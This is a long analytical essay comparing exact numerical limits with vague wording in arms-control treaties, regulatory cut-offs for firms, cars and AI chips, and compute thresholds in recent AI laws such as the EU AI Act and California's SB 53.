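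The INF Treaty ended after a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty exempted missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and a country could test these from a fixed launcher on land. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement from the American intelligence chief's office, Russia tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then at shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

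Russia denied this. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher and gave the range as 480 kilometres, compared with 490 for an older missile, the 9M728. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), a post on the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, reports Russia's explanation that the two had the same engine and fuel system but the 9M729 had a heavier warhead. The display could not prove the missile's range. Inspectors with access to the fuel tank might have settled the matter, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

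Later evidence favours the American account. A Ukrainian military source said that a 9M729 fired in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). That is two and a half times the range Russia had declared. Analysts who reviewed images for Reuters also found debris marked 9M729, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). However, Ukraine has an interest in making the claim, and Russia could have modified the missile since 2019.

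If the American account is right, the exact limit hardly mattered. A missile that flies 1,200 kilometres breaks a 500-kilometre limit, and it would also break a ban on "medium-range missiles" on any sensible reading. On that account, Russia defended the missile by giving a false range, and more precise drafting would not have prevented that.

The INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit did influence designers who meant to obey it. The US Army specified a range of 60 to 499 kilometres for its new Precision Strike Missile, according to the defence publisher Janes. The limit held the missile back only while the treaty was in force. When American forces first fired it in combat, against Iran in 2026, it would have violated the treaty, the Arms Control Association's *New U.S. Short-Range Missile Fired Against Iran* (2026) reports.

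### Uranium at 3.67 per cent

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal had perhaps the best-measured limits of any arms agreement. Iran promised the United States and five other powers that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and would hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride. Bombs usually need uranium enriched to about 90%. The negotiators chose the limits as proxies for the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb, which they wanted to be at least a year. The limits left a wide margin.

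Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had cameras, seals and frequent access to Iran's nuclear plants, and could take samples. They also needed a rule for counting, because uranium comes in several chemical forms. They counted only the uranium itself, so the limit of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride became 202.8 kilograms of uranium.

Small overruns began almost at once, though not in enriched uranium. Iran was supposed to export any heavy water, a material used in certain reactors, beyond its own needs. The text estimated those needs at 130 tonnes. Inspectors found 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 in November. The United States treated 130 as a limit, and Iran pointed out that it was an estimate. Each time, Iran shipped the excess abroad within weeks and the deal stayed in force.

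A joint commission of the parties also decided that some enriched uranium would not count toward the limit, because it was in waste or stuck in equipment and Iran could not readily recover it. This sensibly settled a question that the drafters had left partly open. But the commission at first kept its decisions confidential, and when they became public, critics of the deal called them secret loopholes.

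The same agreement had a vaguer clause in which Iran promised not to carry out certain activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive. In 2017 the agency's head asked the parties to clarify how inspectors should check this, and Russia argued that the agency had no mandate to check it. Inspectors could report enrichment levels to a fraction of a per cent while the parties were still debating whether the agency could look into weapons design at all.

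The Iran nuclear deal broke down even though compliance could be measured well. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, while the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran was within the limits on enriched uranium. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits one at a time, announcing each step in advance. On 1 July 2019 inspectors confirmed that it had about 205 kilograms of uranium, above the limit of 202.8, and a week later they confirmed enrichment to about 4.5%, also above the limit. Because the limits were exact, Iran could show how far it was exceeding them and offer to return to compliance. But the United States did not rejoin the deal, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

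### Bans on biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no numerical limits. Its members may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The drafters had little choice, because laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines, and a limit in grams would be a poor measure of the danger when a few cells can grow into a large stock within days. The broad wording has remained useful because it covers organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1972.

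The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but then violated it by building the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the military cause only in 1992. The convention has no inspectors, and an attempt to add them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft protocol.

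The Soviet Union was producing anthrax by the tonne, which no list or limit would have allowed, and it relied on secrecy rather than on a generous reading of "peaceful purposes", so the vague wording was not to blame for the violation. In 1985 the Reagan administration found that the Soviet Union "has violated" the biological convention but only "likely violated" the test ban, which was more precise, in a report quoted in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. However, the American case on biological weapons included weak evidence about "yellow rain", an alleged toxin in South-East Asia that several scientists identified as bee droppings.

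Vague wording mattered more in disputes over defensive research. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to see how it worked, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. American officials considered this legitimate protection. Some arms-control experts thought that building a bomb broke the convention whatever the motive, and no body had the authority to decide which side was right.

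The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a general ban with lists of particular chemicals and the exact amounts at which duties begin. Under the ban, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The lists include phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War but is also a raw material for plastics. A government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and plants that make more than 200 tonnes are open to routine inspection. Exceeding these thresholds is legal, so a factory gains little by stopping at 29 tonnes, and one that did could still break the general ban.

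Chlorine shows why the drafters wanted both a list and a general ban. It is not on the schedules because it is used worldwide to clean water. When the Syrian air force dropped it on towns, inspectors from the convention's organisation could still treat it as a chemical weapon, and in 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights. A treaty with only a list would not have covered it. The general ban did not prevent the attacks, however, most of which took place after Syria had joined the convention.

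Members can also add missing agents to the lists later. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that the schedules did not include. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The general ban already covered Novichok, but the members added two families of such agents to the schedules in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. This is a much better record than that of the biological convention, even though the core of both treaties is a ban that depends on purpose. The chemical convention has inspectors, exact lists of chemicals that they use to decide where to look, and a permanent organisation to interpret the rules. But the ban is still vague in places. In 2002 Russian forces pumped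 a sedative gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia relied on an exception for law enforcement, and members argued for years over whether it covered such gases.

### Comparing the cases

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite these agreements. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), for example, cites the nuclear, biological and chemical ones. Counting the successes of exact and vague treaties would be a poor way to test which wording works better, because drafters do not choose their wording at random. They put numbers on ships, missiles and kilograms of uranium partly because these can be counted, and used broader terms for germs because counting them would mean little. A difference in outcomes could reflect the weapons rather than the wording.

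The cases also include only agreements that governments concluded. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers, but the talks failed because the Americans and the British could not agree on the numbers. They might have agreed on a vaguer text, though it might also have achieved nothing. Talks on a complete test ban failed repeatedly from 1958 onwards, largely over how to verify it. Nobody has a full list of such failures, so nobody can say how often insisting on exact terms has prevented a useful treaty.

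Comparisons within a single treaty are more informative, since the parties and the weapon stay the same. The limit on nuclear tests was 150 kilotons both before and after 1990, but the accusations largely stopped once the two sides could measure each other's explosions up close. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations also contributed. In the Iran deal, inspectors could settle questions about enrichment quickly, but the parties could not agree on who should check the clause on weapons design. The INF Treaty's 500-kilometre threshold never changed, but inspections ended in 2001, and American intelligence dates the start of the secret missile's development to about the middle of that decade. Inspectors might not have found the missile anyway, because they visited only declared sites.

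Exact wording seems to help when the parties can also check the number, so far as these cases show a pattern. In Iran, where inspectors had good access, a dispute over a small overrun lasted weeks. Without such access, navies declared false tonnages, and the superpowers argued for more than a decade about how to interpret seismic waves. Vague wording did not always lead to failure, since the Chemical Weapons Convention centres on a broad ban and has done fairly well.

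Parties often gamed the limits, but this seldom destroyed a treaty. Navies built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit and missile designers kept ranges to 499 kilometres, just below the INF Treaty's 500-kilometre threshold, yet the limits still had some of the effect that the parties wanted. Japan renounced the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, because they no longer liked the terms. The INF Treaty comes closest to an exception, but there the United States accused Russia of secretly exceeding the range limit by a wide margin and using an exemption for test launchers as cover.

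How quickly a treaty's problems can be fixed may matter most for AI. Governments took eight years to close the loophole for small aircraft carriers and sixteen to fix the measurement of nuclear tests, and both times they had to negotiate and ratify a new text. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took a little over two years to add Novichok to its schedules, using a shortened amendment procedure. Iran's surplus of heavy water in November 2016 was gone in about a month, because inspectors reported it promptly and Iran could ship it out. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a treaty that needed ratification for every change in its cut-off would be out of date most of the time.

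## Behaviour just below a cut-off: studies of firms, cars and chips

Navies in the 1920s built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit, but nobody can say how heavy the ships would have been without the Washington Naval Treaty. When a rule applies to thousands of firms or products, economists can answer that kind of question by looking for bunching, an unusual crowding of cases just on the favourable side of a cut-off.

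### How economists measure bunching

Researchers first count the cases at each value, such as the firms with 40 employees, with 41, and so on. They set aside the values near the cut-off, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and use the curve to predict how many cases there would be near the cut-off without the rule. If $c_j$ is the real number of cases at value $j$ and $\hat{c}_j$ is the predicted number, the excess $B$ on the favourable side and the gap $M$ on the other are

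$$B = \sum_{j\ \text{favourable}} (c_j - \hat{c}_j), \qquad M = \sum_{j\ \text{unfavourable}} (\hat{c}_j - c_j)$$

Suppose a law applies to firms with 50 or more employees, and the curve predicts 1,000 firms at each of 49, 50 and 51 employees. If the real counts are 1,600, 600 and 800, the excess at 49 and the combined gap at 50 and 51 are both 600, so about 600 firms seem to have stayed below 50 because of the law.

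Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, a review of this research, distinguishes kinks from notches. At a kink the rate changes, as when income above some level is taxed at a higher rate. At a notch the total burden jumps, as when a firm's fiftieth employee brings a new set of duties. Notches give people a stronger reason to stay just below the cut-off. A cut-off in an AI treaty would normally be a notch, because every duty would apply to a model one operation over the line.

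The method detects only small changes made to stay below a cut-off, so it misses a developer who switches to a completely different way of building models. It also needs many cases. Developers release too few frontier models for anyone to fit a reliable curve to their training compute, so nobody could use this method to tell whether Anthropic was avoiding the 10^26 line this year. The method can't distinguish firms that stopped hiring from firms that recorded a false number of employees, since both produce the same spike in the records.

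### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council (an elected body that represents the staff), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other things. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) looked for the effect of these laws in tax records from 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year. They focused on roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

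Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms with $n$ employees is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. Garicano and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at about 1.8, which implies that there should be around 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. The actual drop was far steeper. There were more firms with 46 to 49 employees than the power law predicts, and fewer with 50 to about 58. Above that, the distribution followed a power law again, but at a lower level. American firms show no such bulge, so a general preference for certain numbers does not explain it. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had 49 again the next year, whereas only 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52 stayed the same size.

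Garicano and colleagues calculated from the shape of the distortion that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Their main estimate of the loss to the French economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. They doubted that false reporting could explain much of the spike, since workers are hard to hide and France employs thousands of inspectors. Employees of firms just under the threshold also worked about 3.6% more hours than expected, as if their employers were avoiding new hires.

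Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) tested this doubt in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. Employers report their own headcount in the tax records. They also send the social security system a separate record for each worker, which determines that worker's pension and benefits and is much harder to falsify. When Askenazy and colleagues used these records to recalculate each firm's headcount under the tax definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

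On the tax forms, the share of firms that left out exactly one employee jumped among firms that really had 50, and the share that left out exactly two jumped among firms with 51. The pattern was still faintly visible in firms more than 20 employees over the cut-off. There were no similar jumps in over-reporting, which random mistakes in the social security records would have produced.

Declaring a false headcount also helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the real headcount reached 50. The tax office had little use for the declared number and did not check it. Employees and unions could look it up but had no access to the data behind the real one. A dispute over one firm's headcount for November 2004 reached France's highest civil court only in 2017. The employer's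 auditor had counted 49.98 workers and the works council's auditor had counted 50.31, and the court accepted the second figure.

Askenazy and colleagues have the better evidence about headcounts, because they compared two records of the same firms. Their results cast doubt on the estimate of 3.4% of GDP, which assumes that firms obeyed the law. They also found that firms declaring 49 employees later grew about as fast as those declaring 50 or more. Some firms probably did hold back from hiring, as the longer hours suggest, but much of the spike just below 50 seems to come from firms under-reporting their headcounts. Inspectors under an AI treaty would likewise need a record of training compute that is harder to falsify than the developer's own figure, such as electricity use or logs from the chips.

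Studies of Italy, Portugal, India and Sri Lanka found that such thresholds had relatively little effect on the spread of firm sizes, although growth did slow just below them. Garicano and colleagues, who mention these studies, suggest that those countries may have too many overlapping rules, patchy enforcement or poor data. The French spike is therefore unusually clear, and not every legal threshold should be expected to produce one like it.

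### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan sets fuel-economy targets that depend on a car's weight. The target drops in steps as weight rises, so a few extra kilograms can move a car above a cut-off and give it an easier target.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found clear bunching just past the steps. They estimate that carmakers responded to the rule by making 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which is the opposite of what the government wanted, and are more dangerous to other people on the road. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the extra weight at around a billion dollars a year.

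The carmakers really did add the weight, so they reported nothing false. They still gamed the rule, because they made their cars worse by its own standard to qualify for an easier target. A carmaker that fitted a more efficient engine instead would have complied as the government intended. Both cars pass the test, so telling gaming from intended compliance requires looking at what the rule was meant to change, in this case how much fuel cars burn.

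The government had a reason to take weight into account, since a flat target for every car would cost makers of large cars much more than makers of small ones. Ito and Sallee's simulations suggest that weight-based targets were better than a flat target, despite the gaming, but that a flat target would have done better still if carmakers could trade credits. AI negotiators may be tempted by similar allowances, such as a higher compute limit for medical models, which would give developers a reason to make a general model look medical.

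### American limits on AI chips

The closest case to an AI treaty is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, has set exact limits on chips since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier AI models.

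The main yardstick is a score that BIS now calls total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP), the product of those two numbers, is about 15,800. The 2022 rule used essentially the same score and covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Fast links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. The thresholds closely matched Nvidia's best-selling AI chip of the time, the A100, which scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

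Within about a month Nvidia had the A800, a legal version of the A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 the company did the same to its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Free until October 2023 |
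| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | On sale from 2024, with interruptions |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The rule blocked the A100 but allowed the H800, which had more than three times its processing score. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024. Its engineers set aside about 15% of each chip's processors to manage data traffic, partly to cope with the slow links, which was a real but modest loss of computing capacity.

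Nvidia obeyed the rule, and BIS had chosen to allow fast chips with slow links. But the redesign largely defeated the rule's purpose, because Chinese labs could do much the same work with the chips they were allowed to buy. The controls as a whole still had some effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the restrictions on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money.

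In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which included both the A800 and the H800. It also added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that test, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each under the TPP limit. For a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, the controls began at a density of 3.2.

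Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Nvidia made it from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with many of the processors switched off. The unused silicon still counted towards the area. If Nvidia had fitted the same performance into less than 740 square millimetres, instead of 814, the H20 would have been over the density limit. The idle silicon helped the chip meet the rule, as extra weight did for Japanese cars, although Nvidia may have reused the design mainly to save time and money.

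The H20 came closer to complying with the rule as intended. Nvidia gave it 85% less processing performance than the H100, which makes it a poor chip for pretraining large models. But the 2023 rule didn't limit memory speed, and the H20's was higher than the H100's. Memory speed often determines how fast a trained model can generate text. It also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model has to produce many attempts. As labs moved more of their effort to reinforcement learning, the rule's limits became a worse measure of what BIS cared about. The US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant the licences.

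In January 2026 BIS loosened its controls on advanced AI chips bound for China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that BIS had normally refused licences for these chips but would now consider some applications case by case. Exporters have to certify that the United States has enough supply, have a third party test the chips there, and guard against misuse by remote customers. According to the Compute Law Blog, the new policy covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, and names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

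The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the new limit. AMD launched it in 2024, more than a year before the limit existed, so BIS must have set the limit to fit the chip, as negotiators had done for British cruisers in 1922. A product just below a cut-off is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless the cut-off came first. The new limit is also nearly nine times the H20's score because the government changed its mind about which chips could be sold, not because of anything chip designers did.

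### Renting chips abroad

People can avoid a rule without bunching just below its cut-off. The US Clean Air Act restricts polluters in counties with dirty air but exempts small polluters. Ito and Sallee cite a 2000 study by Becker and Henderson, who found no evidence that firms manipulated their size to qualify for the exemption. Firms instead moved to counties where the restrictions did not apply.

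Chinese AI companies could do something similar by renting chips in other countries. BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A company in China could therefore use chips in a foreign data centre even if it was illegal to ship those chips to China. The definition of an advanced chip, which BIS had spent years refining, did not affect these customers.

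A related gap concerned Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) discusses whether firms with operations in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's newest chips there without licences. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

BIS closed much of the rental gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The aim is to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026).

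The rule defines "significant" as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster, which is about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. This limits the speed of computing and not the total, so a customer can do more by running the chips for longer. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 operations, a little over a year to perform 10^25, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The threshold is far below the computing power used for the largest training runs.

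A customer could try to get round the limit by renting slightly less than it allows in each of twenty data centres. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked data centers" together, meaning centres whose networks let them share resources and work as a unified whole. To train one large model across all twenty, the customer would have to connect them, which would probably make them linked. But it could run twenty copies of a finished model with hardly any connection between them. The exact threshold therefore depends on how much connection someone decides is enough to count as "linked", which is a fairly vague word.

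Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether regulators might count the sites together, and whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. Separation could serve the rule's purpose if it keeps those customers' total low, or it could be gaming if it only divides a large service into small pieces. It is too early to know which will be more common. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until January.

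### How large gaming gets and what limits it

Japanese carmakers gamed the cut-offs modestly, adding an average of 11 kilograms across all vehicles, or about 1% of a car's weight. Gaming was almost total for AI chips, because for about a year Nvidia met the limit by changing a single number while keeping nearly everything its customers wanted.

Much of the difference comes from how hard it is to adjust. A carmaker that adds weight has to redesign the car and sell one that uses more fuel. Nvidia only had to slow the links on a chip it already made, and a French employer only had to report 49 employees. AI developers would find some responses hard, such as training with a tenth of the compute, and others easy, such as leaving the operations used to generate training data out of the total. Drafters can do most about the easy ones, by stating what counts towards the total and giving someone the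 power to check.

The size of the gain from being below a cut-off matters too. Firms that declared just over 50 employees made about 55,000 euros a year less profit than those that declared just under, according to Askenazy and colleagues, and that difference was enough to make false reporting common when it carried no real penalty. For Nvidia, the gain was access to a market worth billions of dollars a year. A ban on models above a capability cut-off would give the largest AI developers a similar incentive to stay below it.

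Regulators can also move the cut-off. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that enabled AI in China, she would control it the very next day. In practice BIS took about a year to stop the A800 and well over a year to act on the H20. Still, the licence requirement of April 2025 left Nvidia with stock it could not sell and led to a charge of 4.5 billion dollars. A designer who expects the cut-off to move has a reason to stay well below it, or to ask the regulator first.

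A treaty body would find it hard to act even that quickly, since BIS did not need China's consent. Frequent changes would also make the treaty less predictable, and governments might suspect that a rival was moving the cut-off to cover their models and exempt its own.

The evidence on firms should carry over fairly well to the companies under an AI treaty, which will compare the cost of changing a model with the cost of crossing the limit. It carries over less well to governments, which care about security and prestige as well as money and must consider how rivals would react to a model just under the limit. Those rivals also have intelligence services, while a French union had no way to find out how many people a firm employed. Governments might therefore be more careful than employers were.

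Unlike firms, governments can also classify the evidence, reinterpret the treaty or leave it. In the cases of firms, cars and chips, the government that wrote the rule at least meant to restrain the companies it regulated. Under a treaty, a government may want its own developers to game the cut-off, and may help them do it. The amount of gaming among firms is therefore a poor guide to the amount among states, which could well be higher where each government checks only its own companies.

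## AI laws and agreements: how vague definitions and compute cut-offs have fared

Governments began putting compute cut-offs into AI rules in October 2023, so there are three years of experience with the kind of number an AI treaty might use. That experience is limited, because most of the rules have been enforceable for less than a year and none prohibits building a model above the cut-off. The rules also come from single governments or the European Union. Rival governments have so far agreed only on texts without numerical cut-offs.

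### How 10^26 became the American number

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the federal government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data was mainly biological, such as DNA sequences. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time. The figures were a stopgap until the commerce secretary worked out a fuller definition, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before that happened.

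The stopgap line of 10^26 remained in use after the order ended. In February 2024 a Californian state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced a bill with the same line, SB 1047, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. The legislature added a second condition, that the computing had to cost more than 100 million dollars. It also set a lower line of 3 × 10^25 for anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further for their own purposes). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which still used 10^26. Lawmakers seem to have kept the number mainly because it was already there, as Schelling's account of focal points would predict.

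Under SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

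The July 2025 version of the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. By September, legislators had removed that power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' objections, according to a later Assembly analysis.

Instead, the state's technology department recommends updates to the law each year (Governor of California, 2025). It took public comments for the first round until June 2026 (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). Only the legislature can change the number. Its members accepted that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that they might then have to legislate again (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

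New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version also used the 10^26 cut-off, but it had a computing-cost test instead of California's revenue test. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test.

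Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three and approves of their focus on transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair defence of the duties, which leave developers to write their own safety plans, but the cut-off has no such flexibility. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice.

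### The European line and the judgement around it

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a vague definition, to which negotiators added an exact compute cut-off. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the Commission's guidelines (copy on PPC Land, 2025). When negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023, it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

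A developer whose model is above the line can argue that the presumption is wrong for that model, but the developer has the burden of proof. The Commission considers how far the model is over the line and anything else that affects its capabilities, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. As Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes, the Commission can also designate a model below the line. It bases this decision on factors such as test results, the training data and the number of users. It can also change the cut-off itself, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

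| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Revenue test | Officials can depart from the line in a particular case | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | No | Commerce secretary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | None | Yes, in both directions | European Commission |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | 500 million dollars, for the heavier duties | No | Legislature |

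Without the number, a model's status under the phrase "high-impact capabilities" would depend on its rank. A model that matched the best in the world in 2024 is far behind the best today, so the definition alone, read literally, no longer covers it, although it can do everything it could do before. The presumption keeps the model covered because its training compute is still above 10^25.

No known dispute has depended on the meaning of the phrase, and no developer is known to have been surprised by it. This is weak evidence about vague definitions in general, because developers can use the compute cut-off and hardly anyone has had to rely on the words alone. The first real test of the wording would come if the Commission designated a model well below 10^25 over its developer's objections.

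### How the EU counts operations

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25, and their estimates may be off by up to 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. They can estimate from the hardware or from the design of the model:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{rated speed} \times \text{share of rated speed achieved}$$

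$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. The 6 is a rule-of-thumb estimate of the number of operations per parameter for each training token.

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 to allow both estimates of its training compute. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which gives 4.0 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit numbers. The second estimate is 21% higher than the first, which is within the permitted error.

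A 30% error in estimating compute matters only near a cut-off. A developer that honestly reports 0.99 × 10^25 operations, just under the European cut-off, could have used 1.29 × 10^25. The American cut-off is ten times the European one, a gap far larger than any such error. Compute is much easier to estimate than the yield of a Soviet nuclear test was, at least for someone with the developer's records.

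The Commission has answered several of the harder questions about what counts towards a model's compute total. If a developer distils a small model from a large one, the small model's total includes the compute that went into the large one. Otherwise a developer could train a huge model, keep it in-house and sell a smaller version that falls below the cut-off. California's definition does not mention distillation.

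A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the duties would apply to a company that used more than 10^25 operations to modify it. This gives companies another cut-off to stay under, though under the guidelines it is only indicative.

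The guidelines also count compute that developers spend on generating training data. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects that when only part of a generated dataset ends up in the final training data, nobody can isolate the compute used to generate that part. This objection is plausible, since developers generate far more text than they keep, though a lobbyist has a reason to exaggerate such problems. The submission also calls the 10^25 threshold too blunt and asks for a higher one.

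The EU's 10^25 cut-off, the best designed of these, has been enforced for only four months, by a small office. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before that date. EU lawmakers amended the Act earlier in the year, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but left the cut-off unchanged. By October the Commission had not yet asked for technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

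### Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December

The American cut-off ran into a serious problem when Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, fell below it. Some were well below it. Laboratories normally keep such figures secret from competitors. According to IT之家, McCandlish accepted that publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage, but thought the matter had become too important to hide.

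He said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needs, and that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect. He also expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. He still considers compute an important input, but he wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

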